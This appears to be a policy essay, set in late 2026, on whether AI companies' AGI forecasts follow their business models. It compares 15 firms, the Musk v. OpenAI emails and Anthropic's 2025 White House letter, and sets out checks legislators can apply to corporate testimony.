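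If companies were warning of extinction to distract the public, they chose a weak message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that hearing about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raises concern about AI more than hearing about extinction. They also found that campaigns centred on extinction had not led to sustained public action, although they wrote before the public alarm of autumn 2026.

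In May 2023, senators asked Altman about election misinformation, songwriters' rights, local newspapers and children, and Blumenthal said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs. Altman had three detailed proposals for licensing future models. He said he didn't yet know who should be liable for harm, and that OpenAI was still talking to artists about payment. He called privacy law "very far out of my area of expertise", though he thought people should be able to delete their data and keep it out of training. He could influence what Congress might do without changing the subject, because the only problem for which he had brought a detailed plan was the one furthest from OpenAI's current products.

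## What the cases have in common, and what explains it

Altman's plan for licensing future models suited OpenAI, but one company's testimony can't show whether beliefs across the industry follow business models. The table compares 15 companies as of late 2026. It gives each company's most recent clear statement and marks the dates of older ones. Each timeline uses the speaker's own definition of AGI.

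| Company | Customers | Products | Need for outside capital | Stated timeline | Stated danger | Main change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumers, increasingly businesses | Frontier models | Very high | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Unsolved safety problems; slowdowns may be needed | Dropped promises that limited it, kept its forecasts |
| Anthropic | Businesses | Frontier models | Very high | Late 2026 or 2027 (said in 2025) | 10–25% chance of disaster on the scale of civilisation (2023) | Dropped its promise to pause alone |
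| xAI | Consumers and businesses | Frontier models | Very high | Superhuman at digital work by the end of 2027 | 10–20% chance of catastrophe | Missed two dates and set later ones |
| Google DeepMind | Advertisers, consumers, cloud customers | Frontier models | Low, but borrowing | 2028 to 2029 | AI the century's top risk (Legg, 2011) | Forecast shortened sharply in 2026 |
| Meta | Advertisers | Frontier models since 2026 | Low until 2026 | Superintelligence "in sight", no date (2025) | New safety concerns (2025) | Adopted AGI as a goal, then closed its best model |
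| Microsoft | Businesses | Cloud and software, with its own superintelligence team | Low | None; prefers a test of 10% growth | No reassuring answer on control (Suleyman, 2025) | Started that team once its contract allowed |
| Nvidia | AI companies, clouds, governments | Chips | None | Already here | Dismisses talk of doom | "Within five years" became "now" |
| IBM | Businesses | Specialised models, consulting | None | 0–1% chance with today's technology (2025) | Says little about AGI's dangers | Moved from odds to costs |
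| Cohere | Businesses, governments | Smaller models | High for its size | Not with today's technology (2025) | Worth studying, but can distract (2023) | None clear |
| Mistral | Businesses, governments | Smaller models | High for its size | None; dismisses AGI as a religious idea (2024) | American cultural influence (2024) | None clear |
| SSI | None yet | Research towards superintelligence | Total | 2030 to 2045 (2025) | Safety is its stated purpose | Warmed to scale and to selling products |
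| AMI Labs | None yet | World models | Total | Not with language models | "Zero concerns" about extinction | None; LeCun held this view at Meta |
| DeepSeek | Developers, businesses | Open models | None before 2026, now high | Two, five or ten years (2024) | Hardly mentioned | Took outside money, kept its goal |
| Alibaba | Shoppers, cloud customers | Open models, cloud | Low | Already here (2025) | Hardly mentioned | Began to call existing agents AGI |
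| Baidu | Consumers, cloud customers | Models and applications | Low | More than ten years (2024) | Hardly mentioned | No newer date |

### Customers, products and capital

A company's main customers don't reliably predict how boldly it talks about AGI. Among companies that sell largely to businesses, IBM, Cohere and Mistral are cautious, as is Microsoft's Satya Nadella. But Anthropic isn't, though it relies heavily on business customers, and Databricks' chief executive says AGI is already here. Among companies with large consumer businesses, OpenAI and Meta are bold, but Baidu put AGI more than ten years away despite having a very popular chatbot.

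OpenAI is a rough test because its customers have changed. *Why OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN* (University of Washington, 2026) reports that early in 2026 OpenAI executives told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on products for businesses. The company closed its video app, Sora, and paused plans for an erotic chatbot. Weeks later Altman published principles that barely used the term AGI, as one might expect from a company courting cautious buyers. But this restraint had ended by September, when OpenAI was announcing an AI research intern and Altman was citing safety as a reason to delay selling shares. The change of customers was also only partial, since Stratechery had already described OpenAI's plan in 2025 as a consumer bundle combined with a business selling access to its models.

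The cases sort better by what each company sells. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all train large general models, and their leaders either pursue AGI openly or say it has arrived. IBM, Cohere and Mistral sell smaller models to businesses, and their leaders play down AGI. The clearest exceptions are Baidu and Nvidia. Baidu trains large models but thought AGI was far off, and Nvidia sells chips but says AGI is here.

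The match between companies' beliefs and their business models is weak evidence that the business shapes the belief, because companies may choose products that fit what they already believe. People who expect AGI will train the largest models they can afford, while others will sell something cheaper.

A company's need for capital doesn't predict its views on AGI well. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI need enormous sums and expect AGI soon, but Google's forecast is now about as short as theirs, and Nvidia, which doesn't need investors' money, says AGI has arrived. SSI and AMI Labs have relied entirely on investors' money, yet SSI's Ilya Sutskever said AGI could take up to 20 years, and AMI Labs' Yann LeCun thinks the industry's main method will fail.

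A company's beliefs about AGI can also lead it to seek capital. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed that building AI would take enormous amounts of money, even as they opposed each other in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the 2026 trial over whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. In a December 2018 email, included among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk had told Altman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI's leaders had already concluded that AGI required vast computing power, and they sought investors afterwards.

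A company's business shows more clearly in what its leader expects AGI to do. Mark Zuckerberg's assistant would need Meta's glasses, Eddie Wu's superintelligence would run on clouds like Alibaba's, and Jensen Huang's armies of agents would need Nvidia's chips. Leaders with similar businesses disagree about dates, but none of them describes a successful AGI that leaves his own company with nothing to sell. (Liang Wenfeng came closest, when he told DeepSeek's investors that model companies wouldn't keep most of the profit.)

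### Why 15 companies are so few

Three yes-or-no axes give eight possible market positions, so the 15 companies average fewer than two per position. The companies also aren't independent of each other, since Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and Nvidia has invested in five of the 15.

Choosing different quotations could also change a row. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, quotes several AI leaders. Altman sounds certain ("it will happen"), while Demis Hassabis thinks "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". By October 2026 Hassabis was forecasting AGI within two to three years, which is compatible with needing another innovation or two, but a reader who saw only this quotation might conclude that he expected a long wait. Both remarks are about what AGI requires, and predicting a date also requires guessing how quickly somebody will supply it.

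Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even for the same milestone, changing how the question was framed could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Much of the gap between Huang's "now" and Arvind Krishna's 1% could therefore disappear if they agreed on a test for AGI.

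All 15 companies also watched the same technology improve. Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025), in *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears*, found that AGI was coming up less at a San Francisco summit of founders and investors in November 2025, and that the founders preferred to talk about agents. By the next autumn Huang had declared that AGI had arrived, and Hassabis had shortened his forecast twice. When leaders with different businesses change their tone at the same time, the cause is more likely to be the technology, or fashion, than their companies' finances.

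### A chart of belief against need

The talk show TBPN broadcast a similar comparison on 7 November 2025, a ranking of chief executives based on a chart by the hosts' colleague Tyler Cosgrove. Cosgrove explained on the show that the horizontal axis shows how firmly each leader believes AI will be able to match the economic output of a median person, and the vertical axis shows how much the leader's company needs AGI.

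Dario Amodei went into the corner for people who firmly believe in AGI and greatly need it. Nadella went near the centre, because Microsoft would do very well if OpenAI succeeded and quite well if it didn't. Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai believed in AGI without needing it, since rockets and search advertising make money without it. Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents out computing power, landed in what Cosgrove called a "weird place", needing AGI without believing in it. TBPN Digest adds that Apple's Tim Cook neither believed in AGI nor needed it.

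If needing AGI made executives believe in it, the points would lie along a diagonal from Cook to Amodei, but only about half of them do. TBPN Digest makes the match look closer than it was by moving Pichai into the high-need group, where the broadcast did not put him.

The axes are not very reliable, because Cosgrove explained that "needing AGI" meant only needing AI to keep becoming more economically valuable, and nearly every company in the industry needs that. The people in the studio also disagreed about OpenAI's need. One host thought OpenAI increasingly resembled a junior version of the big cloud companies and would be fine if its models stopped improving. TBPN Digest said OpenAI's spending commitments would be hard to justify without breakthroughs, although it put them at $140 billion, a tenth of the figure Altman had given ten days earlier.

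Cosgrove also inferred some of the beliefs from how the companies behaved. He argued that if Huang really believed in AGI, Nvidia would keep its chips and train its own model. He therefore assumed a connection between belief and business when he made the chart, so the chart can't be evidence for that connection. He also overlooked the possibility that selling chips to everyone is the best way for a chip company to profit from AGI. Nvidia continued to sell its chips after Huang announced, ten months later, that AGI had arrived.

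TBPN Digest similarly inferred from Nadella's willingness to rent computing to other companies that he doubted any one company would win everything. Perhaps he did, but he also gave a technical reason, quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025). A single breakthrough in how models work could make data centres built around one model's design a waste of money, so he wanted data centres that could run many kinds of model. Someone who expected AGI but didn't know what kind of model would produce it would want the same thing.

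OpenAI bought TBPN in April 2026. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026) told the company's staff that the show was one of the places where the conversation about AI was really happening. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) described the purchase as an effort to shape that conversation, but also reported that the show would keep its editorial independence. The purchase came five months after the chart, so there is no reason to think it influenced Altman's position on it, though a new version would deserve more suspicion now that OpenAI owns the show.

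### Two essays with the same structure

In the autumn of 2024, Altman and Amodei each published an essay about the good that AI could do. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* reads like prophecy and is about 1,000 words long, a tenth the length of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which reads more like science. Barkett (2026) compared the essays closely in *The Compulsory Imaginary* and found that Altman and Amodei make the same four rhetorical moves.

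Altman and Amodei both begin their essays by distancing themselves from hype, but then hype AI heavily. Amodei wrote that he was put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecast a doubled human lifespan and cures for most diseases. Both essays also present AGI as the next step in a history already under way. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked". Amodei thinks humanity was already heading towards democracy and that AI could speed this up.

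Barkett argues that when either man concedes a risk, he doesn't change his forecast. Altman, for example, admits that AI will change jobs, then observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Both men also describe a future that depends on companies like theirs without mentioning competitors, investors or revenue.

Barkett argues that two rivals with different cultures have strong incentives to sound different. He attributes their similarity partly to their shared position as private companies building a technology with enormous consequences and few rules. He thinks such a company has to explain why it, rather than anyone else, should be in charge of the future. He does not accuse either man of bad faith.

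This is the most direct evidence for a shared institutional position, and it rests on two texts. Barkett chose them partly because both were essays by chief executives for the general public, and they appeared within weeks of each other. Any optimistic essay about a technology is likely to present it as progress and answer objections, so he needed something to compare them with, such as essays by drug company executives or by sceptics of AGI. The lack of a comparable company that writes differently, which he calls "itself informative", mostly means that nobody has tested the claim.

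Some of Barkett's readings are also debatable. Amodei lists five things that would slow even a very intelligent machine, among them scarce data and the time experiments take. He then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Barkett accepts that the list is a real attempt to set limits, but he thinks its rhetorical effect is to make an optimistic assumption look like the result of careful reasoning. But the list seems to have shaped the prediction too, because someone who ignored those limits would have had no reason to stop at a century. Amodei does go on to say he is open to a much larger number.

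The two businesses were also more alike than they appear. Anthropic sold mainly to companies and OpenAI mainly to consumers, but both trained frontier models and needed huge amounts of capital. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion within weeks of Altman's essay. The companies matched on two of the three axes, so an explanation based on market position also predicts similar essays.

Zuckerberg's superintelligence letter is a further test of the pattern. In it he named Meta, contrasted its aims with those of others in the industry and advertised its computing power to researchers. The letter lacks at least the last of Barkett's four moves, so the pattern may not extend to every frontier company. Barkett limits his claim to companies that stress safety, which would exclude Meta and leave very few companies to test it on.

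Barkett concedes that imitation may explain part of the similarity. In another episode, a TBPN host said that "everyone has ten year AGI timelines right now" and traced this to *The Intelligence Age*, Altman's post about superintelligence being a few thousand days away. If one essay could change a whole industry's timelines, companies can come to sound alike even when nothing in their position forces them to.

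### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

The best test of whether a company's public forecasts are strategic is to compare them with its private ones. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked projections that the oil company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 against the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% proved accurate. In public, the company had stressed the uncertainty of climate science. This gap is much stronger evidence of strategy than the fact that doubt about warming suited an oil company.

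To repeat this for AGI, researchers would need dated internal forecasts from AI companies, public statements from the same months, and enough time to see who was right. No public archive of that kind exists. The closest thing is the record of *Musk v. OpenAI*, which consists mostly of emails about money and control.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that his claim against Microsoft also failed. The exhibits are still useful because they show how the founders discussed AGI among themselves.

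OpenAI's founders discussed AGI as something they might really build. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating with Musk over a new for-profit company. The Verge describes emails in which they offered to give up shares and let him fire them easily, but refused a structure that could leave him in sole control of AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared Hassabis might create at Google. If AGI had been only a story for investors, it would be odd to risk losing their main investor over who would control it.

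They were less sure of Altman. In the same email they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and said they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The best private evidence of his sincerity came a year later, when he told Musk that he probably wouldn't take any shares in OpenAI's new company, though he might want some if it became clear that OpenAI would build something valuable but not AGI. He hoped to keep Musk as a donor, so he may have said this partly for effect. In the attached terms, OpenAI similarly advised investors to think of their money as a donation, because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

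The founders were much more calculating about OpenAI itself. Before its launch Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, together about a seventh of the announced sum. Musk also replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing all of OpenAI's science was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer.

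Brockman's private journal supports the same conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he acknowledged in November 2017 that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later.

So the founders' belief in AGI looks much the same in private as in public, while their statements about openness, funding and structure were partly for show. The episode that opened TBPN's November 2025 broadcast fits this pattern. Altman had just written that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The hosts then read out a recent letter in which OpenAI asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centres, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers. The two statements are compatible if read narrowly, but they give very different impressions of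 how much public help OpenAI wanted.

This distinction matters for judging the strategic explanation. OpenAI's cap on profits and Anthropic's promise to pause were also statements about how a company would behave, and both companies dropped them as they became expensive to keep. But the trial record covers only one company, mostly before it had a product, and the two sides in the lawsuit chose which documents to show. Huang, Krishna or Amodei might look more or less sincere if their emails were public.

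### Beliefs that came before the company

The exhibits also show that in June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory of seven to ten people that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as a basic requirement. That October he suggested a safety board whose agreement would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. He also wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, to remove some of the conflict of interest. Altman saw early on that people with a financial stake in a technology may judge it badly, but OpenAI later gave its staff such a stake.

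Shane Legg predicted AGI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Liang bought 10,000 chips before he founded DeepSeek. LeCun criticised language models while at Meta, long before he raised money for an alternative. Selection, in which people start companies that fit what they already believe, explains all these cases better than strategy, in which people profess beliefs that suit their companies. Selection also explains the views of sceptics such as Cohere's founders.

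The idea that belief in AGI came before the business explains Zuckerberg, Huang and Wu poorly. All three ran large companies for years before they said much about AGI, and their statements became bolder when they needed to hire researchers or sell computing. Looking only at founders who succeeded also introduces a bias, because many people must have believed in AGI in 2010 and never built anything. Some founders probably adopted the belief after seeing how well investors received it.

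Musk's emails are a better example of motivated belief. His fear of AI never went away, but the company he trusted to build it was always one he ran or hoped to run. In November 2015 he told Altman that if he really believed AI was the greatest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". In 2017 he insisted on initial control of OpenAI's for-profit company, but didn't get it. By January 2018 he thought Tesla was the only path that could hope to rival Google. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%". In March 2026 he predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI.

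Musk's forecast wasn't absurd. OpenAI overtook Google only after it changed dramatically by raising billions from Microsoft. Musk also wasn't the only one to reason this way. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Brockman and Sutskever didn't want a single dictator to control it. People who believe a dangerous technology should be in safe hands can easily conclude that their own hands are safe.

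Founders' emails record some of their early beliefs, but few employees have left a record of what they believed before they joined. An AI company could distinguish selection from motivated belief fairly easily by asking new staff when they expect AGI and asking them again two years later.

### What insiders know

If better information explains the companies' short timelines, independent forecasters should move towards them as the evidence comes out. To some extent they have. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates by early 2026, with the markets and models centred on the 2030s. (OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's language models drafted most of their report, and researchers checked and revised it.)

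Hassabis had also put AGI in the 2030s in March 2025, before his forecast shortened. But the outsiders may have changed their forecasts partly because the companies influenced them, since anyone can read Altman's or Amodei's forecasts and few people can see the data behind them. Access to that data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. OpenAI met its modest target for an AI research intern on time, but Musk had inside knowledge of xAI's models and was still wrong about 2025.

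Other outsiders still expected AGI much later than the companies did. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier laboratories expected it within one to four years. The median date in the 2023 survey of researchers was 2047, even after moving 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The survey used a demanding milestone and is three years old, so a new one might well show a smaller gap.

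Forecasters have reputations to protect and sometimes attention to gain, but they don't sell models or chips, and they disagree widely too. Sarma and colleagues also report that people who trained alike, work for the same organisation and see the same evidence often disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Since people at the same organisation usually share its business interests, much of the disagreement about AGI would probably remain even if every AI company had the same business model.

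## How to read a company's testimony about AGI

Dario Amodei's company gains if lawmakers think AGI is close, and Arvind Krishna's gains if they think it is far off. A senator who took self-interest as proof that a claim was false would have to conclude from their testimony that AGI is both far off and close. A commercial interest can make a claim weaker evidence, but it can't refute the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much weaker the evidence becomes.

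### How far a statement should move a listener

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive really believes AGI will arrive within three years. If the executive believes it, there is a 90% chance that he will say so at a hearing. If he doesn't, there is still a 60% chance, because the claim helps him raise money. Now suppose he could instead say something that would hurt him if he didn't mean it, such as promising to give up his shares if AGI hasn't arrived in three years. Only 40% of believers would go that far, compared with 5% of the others.

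The table applies these figures to 1,000 such executives, of whom 300 are believers.

| | Easy statement | Costly statement |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who make it | 270 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Others who make it | 420 of 700 | 35 of 700 |
| Chance that someone who makes it is a believer | 270 ÷ 690 = 39% | 120 ÷ 155 = 77% |
| Chance that someone who doesn't is a believer | 30 ÷ 310 = 10% | 180 ÷ 845 = 21% |

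The easy statement raises the legislator's estimate from 30% to only 39%, because believers are one and a half times as likely as nonbelievers to make it. They are eight times as likely to make the costly statement. If an executive would say the same thing whatever he believed, the legislator would learn nothing from it and should stay at 30%. She should lower her estimate only if he were more likely to make the claim when he didn't believe it.

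As the bottom row shows, when an executive has every reason to call AGI close and doesn't, the legislator's estimate should fall to 10%, a bigger change than if the executive had called it close. Liang Wenfeng's refusal to give DeepSeek's investors a date for AGI therefore deserves more attention than many confident forecasts.

These percentages are the chance that the executive is sincere, and he could be sincere but wrong. Suppose the legislator puts the chance of AGI within three years at 50% if the executive believes in it and 20% if he doesn't. Before he speaks, her overall estimate is 29%. The easy statement raises it to 32% and the costly one to 43%. Even very good evidence of sincerity changes her forecast much less than it changes her opinion of the speaker.

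A legislator may not need to settle the forecast. If a law would be worth having at a 20% chance of AGI, her vote doesn't depend on whether the right figure is 32% or 43%.

### Six checks

1. Separate the forecast, the risk claim and the policy request. A witness can be right that AGI is near and that it is dangerous, and still propose a bad law.
2. Ask for a definition, a date and a probability. One forecast with a 50% probability can't be proved wrong, but a record of 20 such forecasts can show whether the speaker's probabilities mean anything.
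3. Write down the hedging words. "Could arrive as soon as 2027" gives the earliest date and leaves out the latest.
4. Ask what the speaker's company gains, from its warnings as well as its promises. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.
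5. Compare the statement with the company's prospectus, its spending and its earlier statements. Investors can sue over a prospectus, but Anthropic notes on the cover of its own that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, which in any case covers risks to shareholders rather than to the public.
6. Ask for internal evidence that outsiders can inspect, such as dated forecasts of what earlier models would be able to do. An evaluator who sees confidential data but can't publish it, as happened to METR, helps less.

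### Anthropic's letter to the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on a national plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) sent a ten-page letter on 6 March. The company forecast that "powerful AI", its preferred term for something like AGI, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and warned that advanced models could help people make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Most of the letter was about what the government should do.

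Anthropic defined powerful AI by four abilities:

- Intellect "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines", with mathematics, engineering, computer science and biology as examples.
- The ability to "navigate all interfaces available to a human doing digital work", such as a mouse, a keyboard and the internet.
- The ability to "autonomously reason through complex tasks over extended periods" of hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed.
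- The ability to "interface with the physical world" by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The letter compared such a system to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much better definition than lawmakers usually get, but it is easier to satisfy than the one it came from. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats Amodei's original 2024 definition, which also requires the system to work at 10 to 100 times human speed and run as millions of copies that can cooperate. The letter left out both requirements, although the comparison to a country depends on the copies. It did refer readers to Amodei's essay.

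The letter had a date but no probability. Amodei had come closer to giving one that February, when he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

Anthropic's caution also varied from page to page. In the introduction it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. That is firmer than Amodei's February statement, since someone almost certain about 2030 should be less certain about a date a year or more earlier. It was also convenient to tell officials this, because it implied that they would have to deal with powerful AI while still in office.

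Anthropic's blog post announcing the letter was firmer still, saying "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It replaced "could" with "will" and narrowed 2027 to early 2027. The post credited this forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay, where he had said that powerful AI might take "much longer". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* had taken that phrase as an admission that he had no clear timeline.

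Press coverage made the forecast sound firmer too. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the next year. Amodei himself still hedged, writing in January 2026 that it could be one or two years away or "considerably further out". But the firmer wording in the blog post was Anthropic's own. It may have been a careless summary, or the company may have wanted to sound bolder in public than in a formal letter. Either way, a staffer should quote the letter and ask the witness which version the company stands by.

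### What Anthropic asked for

The requests differ a great deal in how much they depend on the forecast and how much they would help Anthropic.

| Request | Value if powerful AI is decades away | What Anthropic stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Build up federal testing of AI for national security risks, and keep the AI Safety Institute | Still useful, since weaker models can be dangerous too | Little; it already worked with the institute |
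| Tighten chip exports, including Nvidia's H20 chip, and fund enforcement | Less urgent, and expensive for chip makers | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Help AI laboratories resist theft, with shared intelligence, faster security clearances and new standards | Still useful | Government help in protecting its models |
| Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Much of it might go to waste | Faster access to power for its computing |
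| Find every task where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI | Useful wherever current AI works well | A very large customer |
| Collect better data on AI's effects on work, business and taxes | Cheap and worth having | Almost nothing |

A staffer should question the power request most closely, because it depends heavily on the forecast and would help Anthropic directly. Covarrubias (2025), in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, puts the requested 50 gigawatts at about 4% of US grid capacity. Anthropic justified the figure by predicting that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. The request for economic data needs much less scrutiny, because new survey questions would be worth their small cost even if Anthropic was wrong about everything else.

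The White House published its plan that July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's measures on AI infrastructure, federal adoption, safety testing and security, but still called for strict export controls and transparency rules. The government's agreement on power and adoption is poor evidence that officials believed Anthropic's forecast of a "country of geniuses", since they could want power stations and better software either way.

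Anthropic wrote in a letter that powerful AI could be as little as two years away. In the same letter, it said that companies should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, and that the government first needed the means to gather such evidence. This was a milder request than Amodei had made in 2023, when he asked the Senate for compulsory tests before release. It was odd given the two-year timeline, because the government might finish gathering evidence too late to use it.

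In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei gave his reasons for changing position. He had worried that early laws would create pointless work while missing the real dangers, and weaker measures such as transparency "felt like all that was possible". Now that he believed the risks had arrived, he wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. A sincere forecaster would ask for stronger rules as the danger came closer, so this change counts in his favour. But the draft bill that Politico published four months later required proof in court of an imminent catastrophic risk, a much higher bar for blocking a model.

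### Evidence behind the letter

Anthropic's risk claims had better support than its forecast. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had become better at helping with some aspects of developing biological weapons, and that exercises with the American and British government institutes had confirmed this. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user clearly meant harm, but said DeepSeek's models did not yet pose a direct threat to national security. The admission about Claude is stronger evidence of sincerity than the claim about DeepSeek, because a company usually loses by describing its own model as unsafe but gains by saying so about a competitor's.

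Anthropic cited "current research trajectories" and its chief executive's essay to support the forecast. In the blog post, it added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a new coding tool had improved significantly. An official could have asked to see the graphs behind those trajectories and asked whether earlier versions of the graphs had correctly predicted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abilities.

A company's spending is weaker evidence of its beliefs about AGI than one might expect. Rijo reports that Anthropic's enormous computing commitments stretch over about two decades, so someone who expected AI to become extremely valuable only in 2035 might sign the same contracts. The company's spending on expensive short-term computing suggests more urgency, but demand from existing customers could explain that spending.

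### The score in December 2026

| What Anthropic wrote in March 2025 | What would prove it wrong | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (letter) | Almost nothing | The stated period has just begun |
| Powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 (blog post) | No powerful AI by about spring 2027 | A few months left |
| Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" (letter) | No powerful AI by January 2029 | Two years left |
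| Dramatic advances within two to four years, especially in biological and cyber risks (letter) | No such advances by March 2029 | Already right about cyberattacks |
| Training one frontier model will take about five gigawatts by 2027 (letter) | Much smaller training clusters in 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2025 will "likely mark the beginning" of more visible, large-scale economic effects (letter) | Unclear | Too vague to score |

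AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics this year, so they meet the letter's first condition for powerful AI in that field, but the letter required this in most disciplines. OpenAI's research agents can work on long tasks but often need someone to step in, although the letter allowed for some questions along the way. The conditions about using computers and controlling equipment are easier to meet because the letter didn't specify how well a system must do either.

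A generous reader could therefore argue that powerful AI is here, but Anthropic doesn't seem to think so. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "a year or two longer". A country of geniuses ought to be able to do all of Anthropic's research, but in November the company still did not think it was close to replacing all its researchers with a model.

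On a strict reading, powerful AI hasn't arrived, and the blog post's forecast looks likely to be wrong. The letter's forecast has held up better. Amodei's June essay, published 15 months after the letter, implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about six months later than the letter's range. Elon Musk's predicted date for AI that exceeds all people combined moved 27 months later over a 27-month period.

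It is also fair to compare Anthropic's forecast with rival forecasts. In May 2024 Baidu's Robin Li put AGI more than ten years away. If it arrives in 2028, Anthropic will have been wrong by about a year and Li by at least six. (They defined it differently, so this comparison is rough.)

### What the checks miss

A company can pass all six checks and still be wrong. Amodei's forecast depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power. If that trend stopped next year, several frontier companies would have made the same sincere mistake. They would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, so comparing their words with their spending would have made them look more credible.

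Agreement between witnesses can hide this problem. Suppose each of three executives is one and a half times as likely to forecast AGI within three years if it will arrive by then as if it won't. If they reach their views independently, hearing all three make that forecast should raise a listener's estimate from 30% to about 59%. If the second and third are repeating the first, the estimate should rise only to about 39%. A committee could ask each witness what evidence he has that the others don't.

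Companies can also learn to pass these checks. A good lawyer can give a forecast a definition, a date and a probability, and still word it so that no evidence would count against it.

The checks don't help with people who are never invited to speak. Anyone could answer the White House's request, and METR did so nine days after Anthropic. But a committee chooses its witnesses, and it may prefer famous executives to researchers who left the industry or customers who found that an AI agent didn't work. Even METR isn't a complete outsider. Its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discloses that it had tested models in partnership with their developers and advised many of the leading companies on their safety policies. That experience makes METR a better witness, but it may also lead METR to share some of the companies' assumptions.

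In September 2026 Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The accusation makes Anthropic look honest by comparison, and it may be true. A committee could ask him who lied, when, and how he knows, and then call the people he names and the employees who worked for them.
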